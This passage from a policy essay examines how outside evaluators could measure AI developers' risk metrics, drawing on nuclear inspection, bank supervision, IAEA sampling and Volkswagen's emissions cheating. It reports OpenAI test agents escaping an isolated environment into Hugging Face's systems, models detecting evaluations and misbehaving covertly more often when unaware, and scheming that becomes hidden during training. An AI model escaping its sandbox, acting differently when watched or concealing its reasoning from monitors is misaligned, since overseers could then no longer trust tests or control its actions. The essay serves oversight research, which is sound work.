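The catch rate is harder to verify. If a monitor misses an act of sabotage, the developer probably hasn't recorded it as sabotage, so a recount would repeat the mistake. A better nuclear comparison is the indicator for emergency drills, which gives the share of occasions over two years when staff classified an emergency and notified the authorities correctly and on time. It turns white below 90%. The operator runs and scores the drills, while inspectors watch some and compare their own judgement with the operator's. An evaluator could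 likewise watch a developer test its monitors with planted misbehaviour. However, an operator or developer that writes its own drills can make them too easy.

Verification also can't make up for a poorly chosen indicator. When the scram indicator was new, the industry worried that counting manual shutdowns would make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor by hand when they should. The plant's score would then have improved because its staff took more risks, a dangerous case of Goodhart pressure. The NRC tried an alternative definition but kept the original. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that fewer than 1% of indicator readings had fallen outside green. That could mean the plants were very safe, or that the thresholds were too lenient to reveal much.

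### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel over several years, all while resident inspectors were stationed at the plant. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the pressurised water.

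They had also seen signs of the problem. Boric acid and rust clogged the filters of the plant's radiation monitors so badly that staff had to change them every day or two instead of about once a month. A photograph from a refuelling shutdown in 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits running down from the lid. The GAO concluded in 2004 that the residents had information about the deposits and the filters but did not recognise its significance. Many people in the industry and the NRC believed boric acid would dry into harmless crystals on a hot lid, so the deposits looked like a cleaning problem.

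The residents' failure was therefore mainly one of understanding. The operator made the problem worse by giving the NRC inaccurate information about how thoroughly it had inspected and cleaned the lid, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to settle the criminal case. The performance indicators did not help either, because the leak was far too small to exceed the plant's limits and so they were green.

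There was also a failure to act, at headquarters. In late 2001, NRC staff who were worried about cracked nozzles at plants of this type drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year for an inspection. The operator wanted to wait for its next refuelling, and the agency agreed to let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had agreed largely to save the operator money, but the agency's chairman disputed this. Headquarters took a chance on cracked nozzles, but nobody there knew about the cavity, a related danger that workers found later.

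An evaluator inside an AI company is at least as likely as a nuclear inspector to see a warning sign without recognising it. The nuclear industry had decades of experience with corrosion, but nobody has a settled list of the early signs that an AI agent is sabotaging its work.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

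A dedicated Federal Reserve team supervised the bank but was not based there permanently, as teams at the largest banks are. According to Charnock and colleagues, another American bank regulator keeps examiners permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The case is therefore a better test of sustained attention than of physical residence.

A Federal Reserve review led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, found that the bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had. The supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank's rapid growth had made it, and they were slow to force it to fix the problems they did find. In 2022 they began preparing a formal agreement to make the bank improve its management, but they had not issued it when the bank failed.

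The review also describes how managers changed the bank's model in April 2022 after it showed that the bank was taking too much interest-rate risk. They changed its assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits in the bank, which lowered the measured risk without changing the balance sheet. Supervisors knew that the bank's modelling was weak and planned to raise it formally, but the bank failed first. An AI developer could similarly change its definition of harmful behaviour after measuring a poor catch rate.

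More access would not have solved the main problem in either case, because the inspectors already had most of the relevant information. These cases are only modest evidence about resident inspectors in general, because investigators write long reports about the accidents that inspectors fail to prevent, but nobody can list the accidents that a resident inspector prevented by asking an awkward question.

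The supervisors in both cases also had legal powers that AI evaluators lack. According to Charnock and colleagues, the public report on METR's first engagement inside Anthropic describes no formal process for escalating a problem that the company declined to fix. They recommend that evaluators take findings to a named senior employee responsible for safety, and take serious or unresolved ones to the board. Although the board is part of the company, this would help findings reach someone with authority.

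### The first evaluators inside AI companies

Four engagements in 2026 gave outside evaluators a place inside a frontier developer. METR took part in all of them, and Redwood Research provided staff for two.

| Company and date | Outside staff | Duration | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | One from METR | Three weeks | A subset of the systems for monitoring and securing internal agents, which the evaluator could attack | A single engagement that did not cover how staff handle flags |
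| OpenAI, July and August | Two from METR, one from Redwood | Six days in three visits | About 1,300 agent transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and staff who answered questions | No queries to the main model involved, no direct access to infrastructure data, incomplete records |
| OpenAI, reported in October | One from METR, one from Redwood | Three weeks | The internal system for monitoring misaligned behaviour, which the evaluators could attack | One system, for a fixed period |
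| Anthropic, from October | Six from METR | Ongoing | Company laptops, office space and internal tools | Anthropic can require redactions and can end the arrangement |

METR lists both three-week tests among its published work, and in each the evaluators found previously unknown weaknesses in the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that METR needed specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure to find some of these weaknesses. This is decent evidence that working inside the company can help an evaluator measure a monitor. But neither test was designed to produce a catch rate that somebody could track from quarter to quarter.

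The evaluators spent six days at OpenAI for a different purpose, to work out what the company's agents had done in a July incident and why. The agents, which OpenAI was testing, had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had planned for the evaluators to stay two days, from 29 to 31 July. It invited them back on 5 and 6 August, after their first report raised questions about how staff had assembled the data, and again on 15 and 16 August to give them a fuller set of transcripts.

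The return visits mattered. The evaluators had assumed, for example, that a recurring label in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project. METR explains that they learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, they could easily have published this mistake. They had no right to the additional four days.

More time would not have removed every limit. Charnock and colleagues report that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI's understanding of the incident also kept changing while the evaluators worked.

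These engagements were small by nuclear standards. Assuming five-day weeks, the first three totaled about 63 person-days on site (15, 18 and 30). Two resident inspectors at one plant would spend that much time there in under seven weeks.

The fourth engagement is the first that resembles having inspectors based inside the company. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reported that the six METR researchers have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk. Anthropic says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

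For METR's November assessment, Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and a lot of other internal data. As at Davis-Besse, access to the evidence did not settle what it meant. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and METR acknowledged that researchers on both sides were still very uncertain about it.

### The promises of September and the pilots of November

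The standing arrangement at Anthropic followed a commitment by its chief executive, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that Anthropic follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. The essay calls for slower AI development, and Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the step that would let outsiders verify any promise to slow down. He cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent and wants governments to require other frontier companies to grant the same access.

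Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Charnock and colleagues note that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also signalled general support, which is much weaker than a commitment.

In November OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR is one of them and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, is another. The other two have published some details of their terms:

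- Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four questions for them to investigate: whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can bring such behaviour out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
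- Transluce has a six-week pilot on site, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and cheating.

Both pilots are relevant to risk metrics. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch only what is detectable there, so Apollo's last question is about the highest catch rate such a monitor could have. Transluce will check the instruments OpenAI uses to produce its own figures, which is closer to what nuclear inspectors do when they judge a drill.

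Critics doubt that the pilots fulfil Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said they appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he had offered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the programme does not meet the promise. OpenAI had presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and had not mentioned Altman's stronger promise. Mowshowitz hoped that the pilots would be a step towards fulfilling it.

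The criticism seems right about the terms of access. Apollo's access is limited to the project and ends after four months, while an employee's access normally has neither limit. But six people working for four months provide 24 person-months of work, as much as two resident inspectors provide in a year. OpenAI also agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to find out what Apollo could not examine.

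### Continuous attention and the value of a desk

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute GovAI, think the pace of AI progress already justifies continuous assessment. An evaluator with a fixed deadline may run out of time, or may avoid an unexpected line of inquiry because it would delay the report. After the evaluator leaves, the developer keeps changing its models, the tools its agents can use and the monitors that watch them. A permanent team can investigate these changes as they happen and check whether a fix still works months later. It also doesn't have to renegotiate access and relearn the company's systems for each assessment.

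They accept that continuous assessment requires more resources from both sides, and that periodic reviews could work nearly as well where systems change slowly, though they expect such cases to be rare. Where a permanent team isn't yet possible, they suggest repeated reviews that last until the evaluators have answered their questions. OpenAI's return invitations in August unintentionally had a similar effect.

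A resident inspector at a nuclear plant has the right to see almost anything, keeps watching the plant between inspections, and gains a detailed knowledge of it over years. An evaluator could have the same access, continuity and knowledge while working mostly outside the company. An evaluator who had a desk there but no right to open the logs would depend on what staff chose to show.

Physical presence probably matters less for AI than for reactors. Nuclear inspectors have to walk through a plant to find leaks and rust. AI agents work on computers, and the records needed to measure coverage are data that can be read from anywhere, if the developer allows it. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also understood many of its problems without being stationed there, and more time in its offices would not have made them act sooner.

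There are still practical reasons to be on site. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can safely show more sensitive material to people who use company computers in a secure room than to people who log in over the internet. Evaluators on site can also more easily ask how a system works in practice, and some of the answers are not written down anywhere. An evaluator who reads in a report that staff review every serious flag might learn from talking to them that they are three weeks behind.

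Employees may also censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels that the evaluators can't see, as Charnock and colleagues warn. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants face this too, but they can at least inspect the equipment without anyone's cooperation. For an AI risk metric, evaluators' ability to draw a random sample from the logs without staff choosing it for them matters more than whether they have a company badge.

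### Capture, and what rotation costs

The longer evaluators stay, the greater the danger of capture, in which inspectors drift towards the interests of the company they inspect. Evaluators who eat with a company's safety team every day may come to share its assumptions about which problems are serious, and may become reluctant to embarrass people they like. METR's staff had social ties to employees of AI companies before any METR staff began working inside one.

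In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed the culture of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which had teams of examiners inside the largest banks. One employee told him of seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. This is only one person's recollection, but it suggests that a limit of several years is too long to prevent capture by itself.

Rotation replaces evaluators before their loyalties have shifted too far, or at least limits how long a captured evaluator stays in place. It also brings in someone who hasn't yet learned to see an odd practice as normal. A newcomer to Davis-Besse might have wondered why a filter needed changing every other day, but would also have been less likely to know how often staff used to change it.

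This loss of knowledge is the main cost of rotation. If new evaluators contribute little until they have learned the company's systems, the useful share of their stay is roughly:

useful share = 1 − (learning time ÷ length of stay)

If a resident nuclear inspector needs a year to learn a plant and stays for seven, 86% of the posting remains for work after the learning period. If an AI evaluator needs two months to learn a developer's systems and stays for six, the share is only 67%, so a team of six would do the work of about four. Staying for a year would raise the share to 83%. These learning times are guesses, but they illustrate how short rotations lose more of evaluators' time to learning, which matters when few people can do the work. Charnock and colleagues accept that some evaluation organisations may not have enough staff to rotate them.

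Rotating evaluators may lose somewhat less knowledge than the formula implies, because developers change their systems so quickly that part of a veteran's knowledge goes out of date anyway. An organisation can also replace its evaluators one at a time, so that somebody who knows the company is always there to teach the newcomer. But deciding where to send the evaluators who leave is harder in AI. A nuclear inspector can move to another plant without much worry about trade secrets. An evaluator who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI brings detailed knowledge of a direct competitor, and both companies might object.

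The main alternative to rotation is off-site review. Colleagues who don't work inside the developer periodically examine the embedded team's findings and judge whether they have become too generous. This keeps experienced inspectors in place and requires fewer staff than rotation. Charnock and colleagues recommend it particularly where rotation isn't feasible.

But the reviewers need to see the underlying evidence, not just a draft report. The NRC's regional office supervised the residents at Davis-Besse, but it could not easily correct for warning signs that the residents had not thought worth reporting. Giving reviewers that evidence means showing confidential material to more people, which developers hope to avoid by keeping evaluators on site. A workable compromise might be for the reviewers to visit the same secure room every few months, choose some logs at random and reach their own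 conclusions before reading the embedded team's conclusions.

Distance from the company doesn't guarantee independence either. Officials at the regulator's headquarters decided to let Davis-Besse keep running, not the resident inspectors who worked beside the operator's staff every day. METR's dependence on access affects a reviewer in its own offices as much as a METR colleague stationed at Anthropic. Rotation and off-site review protect against an evaluator's friendships but do much less about an employer's fear of losing access. A second organisation with its own access to the logs would be a better check on that.

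## Checks that come without warning

An evaluator who works inside a company all year sees how it operates on ordinary days, but a company that knows when a visiting evaluator is coming can behave better than usual on those days. Unannounced checks are meant to let visiting evaluators see an ordinary day too.

Suppose a developer switches one of its monitors off now and then, perhaps because it slows the agents down. If the monitor is off on a fraction f of days, a visitor who arrives on a random day finds it running with probability 1 − f. The chance that it is running on all of k separate visits is (1 − f)^k, so:

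chance of finding it off at least once = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If the monitor is off one day in ten and the visitor comes unannounced twelve times a year, the chance that at least one visit finds it off is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. If the company hears about each visit in advance and switches the monitor on, the chance is zero however many visits there are.

Unannounced visits are much less likely to catch rare lapses. Twelve visits have only an 11% chance of exposing a monitor that is off one day in a hundred, and reaching 90% would take 230 visits. The formula also assumes that visitors recognise the problem when they see it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, therefore separates the probability of selecting a faulty item from the probability of identifying the fault. If a visitor notices a switched-off monitor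 only half the time, the 72% chance falls to 46%. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse saw signs of the corrosion for years, so their probability of selection was high, but their probability of identification was close to zero.

The dates must also stay unpredictable. Charnock and colleagues describe spot checks that a developer knows will come at some point within an agreed period. If the agreement sets exactly one visit a quarter, a company that has its visit in the second week can relax for the remaining eleven. Giving every day the same small chance of a visit, regardless of earlier visits, avoids this. The drawback is that some quarters will have no visit and others two or three.

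### How large a penalty has to be

A check can also change behaviour by making cheating a bad bet. Suppose a company gains G by leaving the monitor off, gets caught with probability P, and then pays a penalty L. On average, cheating is worth G − P × L, so it stops paying when

P × L > G

The penalty needs to be only about 1.4 times the gain when the chance of getting caught is 72%, but almost nine times the gain when the chance is 11%.

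*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) assumes that a cheat who gets caught forfeits the gain and suffers a further loss. Honesty is then at least as good as cheating if P ≥ G/(G + R), where P is the chance of detection, G is the gain and R is the further loss. R must be at least nine times the gain if the chance of detection is 10%, and at least nineteen times if it is 5%.

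These conditions assume that the company knows the odds, cares only about averages, and faces a penalty. No outside evaluator can fine an AI developer today, so the penalty is mostly the embarrassment of a bad report, and a developer that can withdraw quietly before publication avoids much of that. But the gain from neglecting a monitor may also be small, perhaps some computing power and fewer interruptions. A lot of bad monitoring probably comes from mistakes, which no penalty deters very well but a random check can still find.

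### How large a sample has to be

Instead of days, an outsider can draw records. Suppose a developer holds N records, of which d are faulty, for instance because a monitor should have read them and did not. The outsider draws n of them at random. Each faulty record escapes with probability 1 − n/N, so all d escape with a probability close to (1 − n/N)^d. Let β be the largest chance of missing every fault that the outsider will accept. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula in the IAEA's safeguards glossary:

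n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/d)), rounded up

For 1,000 records with 20 faulty ones and a 5% chance of missing them all, the formula gives an n of 140, while the exact answer is 138. The formula slightly overstates the sample size because it treats the faulty records' chances of being missed as independent, when each one missed makes the others a little more likely to be drawn. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the exact method never saves more than three samples in cases relevant to nuclear inspection.

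The required sample depends heavily on how common the faults are. If 2% of a million records are faulty, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty record, and a set of only a thousand records would need a sample almost as large. If only 20 of the million are faulty, the outsider needs to sample about 139,000 records for the same chance. Karamuk and colleagues make the same point with a sample of one record in ten, which has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of fifty bad items but only a 10% chance of including a single bad item.

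Random samples are good at exposing widespread failures, such as a monitor that has not been checking the work of a whole team's agents, but they are nearly useless for finding a few acts of sabotage among millions of transcripts. A clean sample shows only that there are probably fewer faults than the number the outsider assumed. Estimating how many there are, with an error margin, takes a different calculation.

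Nuclear inspectors can derive d from physics. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017) gives a training example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA cannot rule out a bomb once 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched fuel is missing, so somebody would have to replace at least 15 assemblies with dummies (d = 15). Inspectors count all 100 assemblies and, for a 50% chance of detecting the dummies, measure whether five chosen at random contain nuclear material. The target is 90% for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which are much closer to being usable in a weapon.

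No such quantity exists for AI, because nobody knows how many unmonitored transcripts would make a disaster likely. An outside measurer would have to choose d by convention, for example by treating a developer's claim of 98% coverage as false if more than 2% of the work went unread.

### How nuclear inspectors use surprise

The IAEA announces most inspections in advance. Under its standard agreement with a country, it gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection if the site handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. The agreement also lets inspectors make some routine visits, chosen by random sampling, without warning. Countries that have accepted an additional protocol must open further locations at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already working on a site need give only two hours' notice to see another building there, or less in exceptional cases.

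Factories that make reactor fuel have an arrangement that is particularly relevant to AI, because material flows through them constantly and a visitor sees only what is there that day. A guide for governments that the IAEA published in 2014 describes how "short-notice random inspections" work:

1. The operator files a declaration in a secure electronic mailbox, normally every day, listing what has arrived and what it is about to ship.
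2. It keeps those items where inspectors can find them for an agreed period, usually one to three working days.
3. The IAEA picks its inspection dates by a random method and gives notice that is typically less than 24 or 48 hours.
4. Inspectors open the mailbox, compare the declarations with the items in front of them, and measure a random selection.

When operators file a declaration, they don't know whether anyone will check it, and they can't change it once they find out. So a few visits a year give them a reason to make every declaration accurate, including those that no inspector tests.

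Only the timing of an inspection is a surprise, and almost everything else is negotiable. On routine inspections, inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points" and see only agreed records. A country can object to individual inspectors, and the rules cap routine inspection of a reactor at 50 person-days a year. A government can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons, as long as the IAEA can still do what it must to give credible assurance. At plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges, whose design is a closely kept secret, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, but only for agreed activities.

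Inspectors' access to a site also has to be arranged in advance. At some plants, inspectors arrive with the notification in hand, and the operator admits them under a procedure that the national authority has already approved. Some countries require a national official to be present at every inspection, and several changed their laws to allow surprise visits, for example by letting someone at the plant stand in until the official arrives. Field trials let everyone involved practise before the real inspections begin.

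The IAEA's guide reports that unannounced inspections can save money. At one group of reactors, inspectors used to stay on site throughout the transfer of used fuel into dry storage. If the machinery broke down, they either went home or waited, sometimes for weeks. The agency replaced their continuous presence with cameras, remote monitoring, mailbox declarations and unannounced inspections. It describes the savings as considerable and the safeguards as no less effective, although it gives no figures and is judging its own programme.

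Charnock and colleagues regard unannounced visits to AI developers as a stopgap until evaluators can be there all the time. In one case, however, the IAEA moved from continuous presence to unannounced visits, which it could do because cameras and seals provided monitoring between visits. A developer's logs might serve the same purpose if outsiders can be sure that nobody has edited them.

### Fixing the records before the draw

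Karamuk and colleagues propose a protocol that is a digital counterpart to the mailbox. They intend it for private AI benchmarks, compliance checks and other audits of confidential data, but it would also suit an AI developer's agent logs.

The developer computes a hash of each record, a short string that changes if anyone alters the record but does not reveal its contents. It signs the list of hashes and registers it with several independent servers. A public network produces a new random number every three seconds, and a number generated after registration determines which records are sampled. The developer has to reveal those records, and anyone can check that they match the hashes. Any sampled record that the developer does not produce counts as a failure.

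Nobody has to trust the developer to choose fairly, or trust a single auditor. The draw is fair as long as one of the required servers is honest and too few members of the random-number network collude to predict its output. The method needs very little computing power, and a laptop prepared 100,000 records in about a fifth of a second. Nobody has yet used the current version outside a test setting.

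Repeated draws are the main way to cheat. A developer could register several versions of the same list, look at the sample each one produces, and publish the most flattering. With ten bad records in a thousand and a 10% sample, a single draw misses all ten 35% of the time, but a developer with five secret attempts gets at least one clean sample 88% of the time. To block this, the protocol lets each server accept only one list under a name agreed in advance, and the outsider checks directly on the servers which list they hold.

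A sample cannot show that the list of logs was complete, because it will not contain agent actions the developer never logged or logs the developer left off the list. Nuclear inspectors deal with a similar problem by counting every fuel assembly as well as measuring a few. For AI, the closest equivalent might be to compare the logs with independent records of how much computing power the agents used.

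### Does surprise change what inspectors find?

Many official air pollution monitors in the United States measure particles only once every six days, on a public schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images, which exist for every day, to compare the air near these monitors on measured and unmeasured days. The air was significantly worse on unmeasured days, by about 1.6% on average. Polluters seem to have briefly reduced their emissions on measured days, especially when a city was at risk of breaking the limit. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on measured days, which suggests that local governments helped to organise the reductions.

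The average gap of 1.6% is small, but it covers many places where nobody had a reason to cheat. A summary by the American Economic Association reports much larger gaps in parts of California, Montana, southern Texas and the Midwest, and the counties with the largest gaps tended to have wood-products factories and mines. An innocent explanation is also hard to find, because a six-day cycle doesn't match the seven-day week, so differences between weekdays and weekends average out.

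A random schedule would not help if the measured party could turn off the instrument. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 American air monitors for suspiciously timed shutdowns and found clusters of them in 14 metropolitan areas. Most monitors showed no such pattern, but AI developers run their own logging systems, so an outside measurer should treat a gap in the logs as a finding rather than missing data.

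The most direct test of surprise inspections found no benefit. In *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (2017), Ehlers and colleagues randomly assigned 23 Danish public hospitals to an unannounced inspection (12 hospitals) or an announced one. Inspectors scored every hospital on 113 indicators of organisation, patient care and safety, yielding 16,202 usable measurements. The failure rate was 0.6 percentage points lower in the unannounced group, a difference well within chance. The confidence interval ran from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher, so the trial more or less rules out a large effect of surprise.

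These results may differ because a factory can easily postpone a dirty process for a day, while a hospital can't retrain its nurses or rebuild its record-keeping in the weeks before an inspection. Danish hospitals had also been working towards the same published standards for years. Surprise should matter most when the thing measured is quick and easy to change and somebody gains from changing it back afterwards.

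California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The inspectors normally arrived without warning, although an employer could insist on a warrant. Because the comparison firms were not inspected, the study is good evidence that random inspections reduce injuries, but it cannot separate the effect of surprise from the effect of being inspected.

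Random selection also has a drawback, because inspectors spend time on places that have done nothing wrong. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, who ran the auditor experiment in Gujarat, studied this in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They worked with the same regulator to double the rate of government inspection at about half of 960 plants, and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When officials chose which plants to visit, they concentrated on those they expected to pollute most. Some of these got ten visits a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. The researchers estimated that a visit chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

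That estimate relies on a model of how the regulator and the plants behave, and the regulator in Gujarat had years of experience with its plants. An outsider at an AI developer knows much less about where to look. Random draws are probably a better use of time at first, and evaluators could move towards targeted checks as they learn which teams or types of work cause trouble. They should still keep some random draws, because a sample picked for looking suspicious can find problems but can't give a fair estimate of a developer's missed share.

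### Surprising the company and surprising the model

American regulators used to certify a new car's exhaust mainly in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected this test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road.

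In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. After the results came out in May 2014, regulators ran their own tests, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted using software that lowered emissions during official tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

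The software responded to the form of the test, so surprise visits to the laboratory would have achieved nothing. The road measurements worked because the software could not distinguish them from normal driving. An outside measurer of AI likewise has to consider separately whether the company expects a check and whether the model can recognize it. If evaluators arrive unannounced and run a familiar set of test questions, the model may still recognize the test. A test that the developer helps evaluators hide in an agent's ordinary work can go unrecognized by the model, even though the company expects it.

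A model can recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Unlike Volkswagen's software, this ability can develop without anyone intending it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) treats it as a by-product of models getting better at reasoning about their circumstances. It can also grow during training. Charnock and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 model mentioned being tested in 2% of cases at the start of one phase of training and in over 20% later, although the training aimed only to make it more capable.

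Models appear to behave differently when they think they might be in a test. Apollo Research summarises work with OpenAI in which researchers edited o3's written reasoning. Removing passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages into other reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Editing a model's reasoning may have side effects, but these are a less likely explanation because the two edits moved behaviour in opposite directions.

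If 24.2% is closer to how the model acts when it suspects nothing, the ordinary test's 13.2% captures only a little over half of the problem. Repeating that test on a hundred random days would make the 13.2% estimate very precise by reducing random error, but it wouldn't reduce the error that comes from the model recognising the test.

Evaluators can't rely on models to say when they suspect a test, either. When Anthropic examined the internal computations of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unstated evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model stated such a suspicion in only 0.8%. A different technique, which translates a model's internal states into text, showed signs of unstated awareness 16% of the time. Because the methods differ, the gap between 6.5% and 16% means little, but either figure would imply that reading a model's reasoning misses most of its evaluation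 awareness.

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume that models are always aware of being tested and that this awareness affects the results of any black-box test, in which evaluators see only a model's inputs and outputs. It asks for white-box access, which includes the model's internal computations, so that evaluators can suppress the signals associated with suspecting a test. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent. Apollo evaluates models commercially and would benefit from the access it recommends, but the experiments support its request because nobody outside Anthropic could have run them without such access.

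An outsider can instead sample real work by drawing last month's transcripts at random. The model had no test to recognise when it did that work, so the sample gives a fair picture of coverage and of misbehaviour common enough to appear in it. Sampling is less useful for measuring the catch rate, which usually requires planted misbehaviour. The monitor is often an AI model too, so the planted actions need to look real to it as well.

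### What an outsider could draw at random

An outsider could sample many things at a developer besides days. Most of the items below come from Charnock and colleagues' list of material that evaluators working inside a company could examine.

| Drawn at random | What the draw could show | What a company with notice could do |
|---|---|---|
| Days or hours | Whether the monitors were running and which agents they covered | Switch monitors on, or pause unmonitored work |
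| Agent transcripts | Which work no monitor read, and what the monitors missed | Offer well-behaved examples |
| Flagged transcripts | Whether staff reviewed the flag in time to prevent harm | Clear the backlog |
| Changes to agents' permissions | Whether agents got more access than their tasks required | Tighten permissions for the week |
| Checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training | Whether bad tendencies appeared and then dropped out of sight | Offer the best-behaved version |
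| Training environments, the tasks and scoring rules a model learns from | Whether the scoring rewards cheating | Repair or leave out the worst ones |

Checkpoints matter because the finished model may not reveal problems that developed during training. A tendency to scheme, meaning to follow instructions openly while secretly pursuing something else, can grow during training and then become invisible if the model stops writing down that part of its reasoning. An evaluator who sees only the final version, or the versions the developer picked, could miss this. Developers can provide checkpoints fairly easily through the same kind of interface as released models, and the tests can run while training continues.

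The sample-size formula is well suited to training environments. Anthropic reviews its environments for incentives to seek power, but it acknowledges that some problematic ones got through and that it has not measured how well the review works. If 20 out of 1,000 environments reward cheating, a random sample of 35 has an even chance of including at least one, and a sample of 140 has a 95% chance. Charnock and colleagues note that such material is sensitive mainly in bulk, so a small sample would reveal few secrets.

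### Is surprise worth the trouble?

Charnock and colleagues see advantages in unannounced checks but raise two objections. First, the checks are expensive to host, so developers might not accept them voluntarily. The developer has to vet the visitors, give them computers, supervise them and find staff to answer questions at short notice, and it may have to pause or change a large training run. Second, surprise adds little when what is being checked is hard to manipulate in advance.

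Cost is a strong objection to surprise visits by people the developer hasn't vetted, but a much weaker one to other kinds of unannounced checks. The IAEA settles its entry procedures long before a visit, and an AI developer could likewise vet a pool of evaluators and set up their laptops at the start of the year. The six METR staff at Anthropic already have laptops and desks, so they could carry out an unannounced check by opening a transcript that nobody knew they would open. Sampling logs that the developer has already fixed with hashes doesn't require a visit.

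Live attacks on a monitor are harder to keep secret, because they can set off false alarms and disrupt real work. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could tag the evaluators' activity so that staff can filter out the resulting alerts. That would protect the company's operations, but reviewers would then know which alerts were tests, so the evaluators couldn't measure how they handle real ones. It might be better for the evaluator to keep a sealed list of the planted actions and share it with one senior person at the company, who can step in if a test causes trouble.

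The objection about targets that are hard to manipulate is valid, and the Danish trial supports it, but how much it matters for AI depends on how quickly a developer could improve what the outsider measures. A developer can widen a monitor's coverage in minutes by changing a setting and clear a backlog of flags in a few days. Training a better monitor takes longer. Changing a model's tendencies may take weeks of further training, although the developer can give the evaluator a different checkpoint immediately.

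A check of old records depends on nobody being able to alter them undetected after learning which ones the outsider will read. An evaluator who already holds hashes of the records can detect changes, so announcing the date of the draw months ahead does not weaken the check. Surprise is most useful for checking things that records capture badly, such as whether the people assigned to respond to an alarm at three in the morning are actually there.

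## How an outside party computes a risk metric

A random draw gives an outside measurer a fair set of records. Turning them into a figure such as the missed share takes several more decisions, and a developer can dispute each of them. The measurer has to:

1. define the population of AI activity that the figure describes
2. obtain a complete list of that activity from a source that the developer's safety team does not control
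3. draw a random sample, and test or label what is in it
4. estimate the metric, with an error margin
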